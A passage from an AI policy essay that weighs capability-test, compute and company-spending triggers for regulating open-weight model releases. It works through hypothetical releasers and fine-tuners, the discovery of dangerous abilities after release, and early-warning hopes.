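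The computing for the test would be a minor expense for a small T. Running 1,000 short tasks once each would cost less than $10, by the earlier estimate for a model of V3's size. Long hacking exercises with tools would cost more, but still very little compared with T's training. T's main difficulty would be getting good questions, since published ones soon become useless and private ones are dangerous to hand out. A public body could solve this by running the test itself on weights that T submits. Waiting a few weeks for the result would burden a start-up with competitors, but much less than hiring biologists would.

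### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would rather not choose between measures of a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the law should apply to the large companies that develop frontier AI, identified by something like their yearly spending on AI research and development. Properties of single models go out of date quickly, and some risks don't belong to any one model, such as poor security or careless use of unreleased systems inside the company. (Ball has since gone to work for OpenAI, as Cheung and Wang mention.)

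This would work well for R if R is a large company. If the line were $1 billion a year, a company above it would have duties for every base model it published, including one trained with only 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and it couldn't avoid those duties by splitting a training run or reducing the parameter count. A regulator could require the company to run the after-RL test on each open release, and would have far fewer organisations to supervise.

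The proposal does much less about T. It assumes that only big spenders can produce the most dangerous models, and open weights weaken that assumption because a T with $300,000 starts with everything R paid for. T might spend enough to qualify in the large case, but it wouldn't in the small case, and neither would R if R were a university. Spending is therefore a reasonable way to choose which releasers must test, but the rule also needs a capability trigger or a low compute filter to cover developers who spend too little to qualify.

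### Danger that appears after release

Özcan and colleagues warn that we may learn a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. All three triggers can fail in this way, though not equally.

Suppose R's standard RL run in January reaches 48 percent, which is under the mark, so R publishes. In June, T uses a better method and reaches 55. If the law requires T to test before publishing, T has duties in June, and U gets nothing until T has met them. If the trigger applies only when a regulator happens to test T's version, say in September, U may already have had the file for three months. T can take down its page and warn people, but the remaining work falls to others. Tse and colleagues say that when an open-weight model is found to be in the red zone after release, mitigation has to move to the wider ecosystem, which means hosting sites, security teams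 and public authorities.

R complied with the rule in January, and it would be unfair to treat the later score as proof that it hadn't. R could still have to tell other trainers and the regulator what it knows, and use the better method to test its next base model. A safety buffer would have helped, because with a mark of 45, R would have had duties before it published.

The Chinese draft excludes technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk argues gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. Any trigger that exempts existing models will create the same incentive, unless it covers new releases from the day the government proposes it.

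Governments may also hope for early warning of dangerous abilities. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect American companies to encounter these abilities first, since the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind, which would give Beijing time to block the next release. Early warning works for unreleased models but doesn't help with a base that people have already downloaded, because T may need only a few weeks of RL to close much of the gap.
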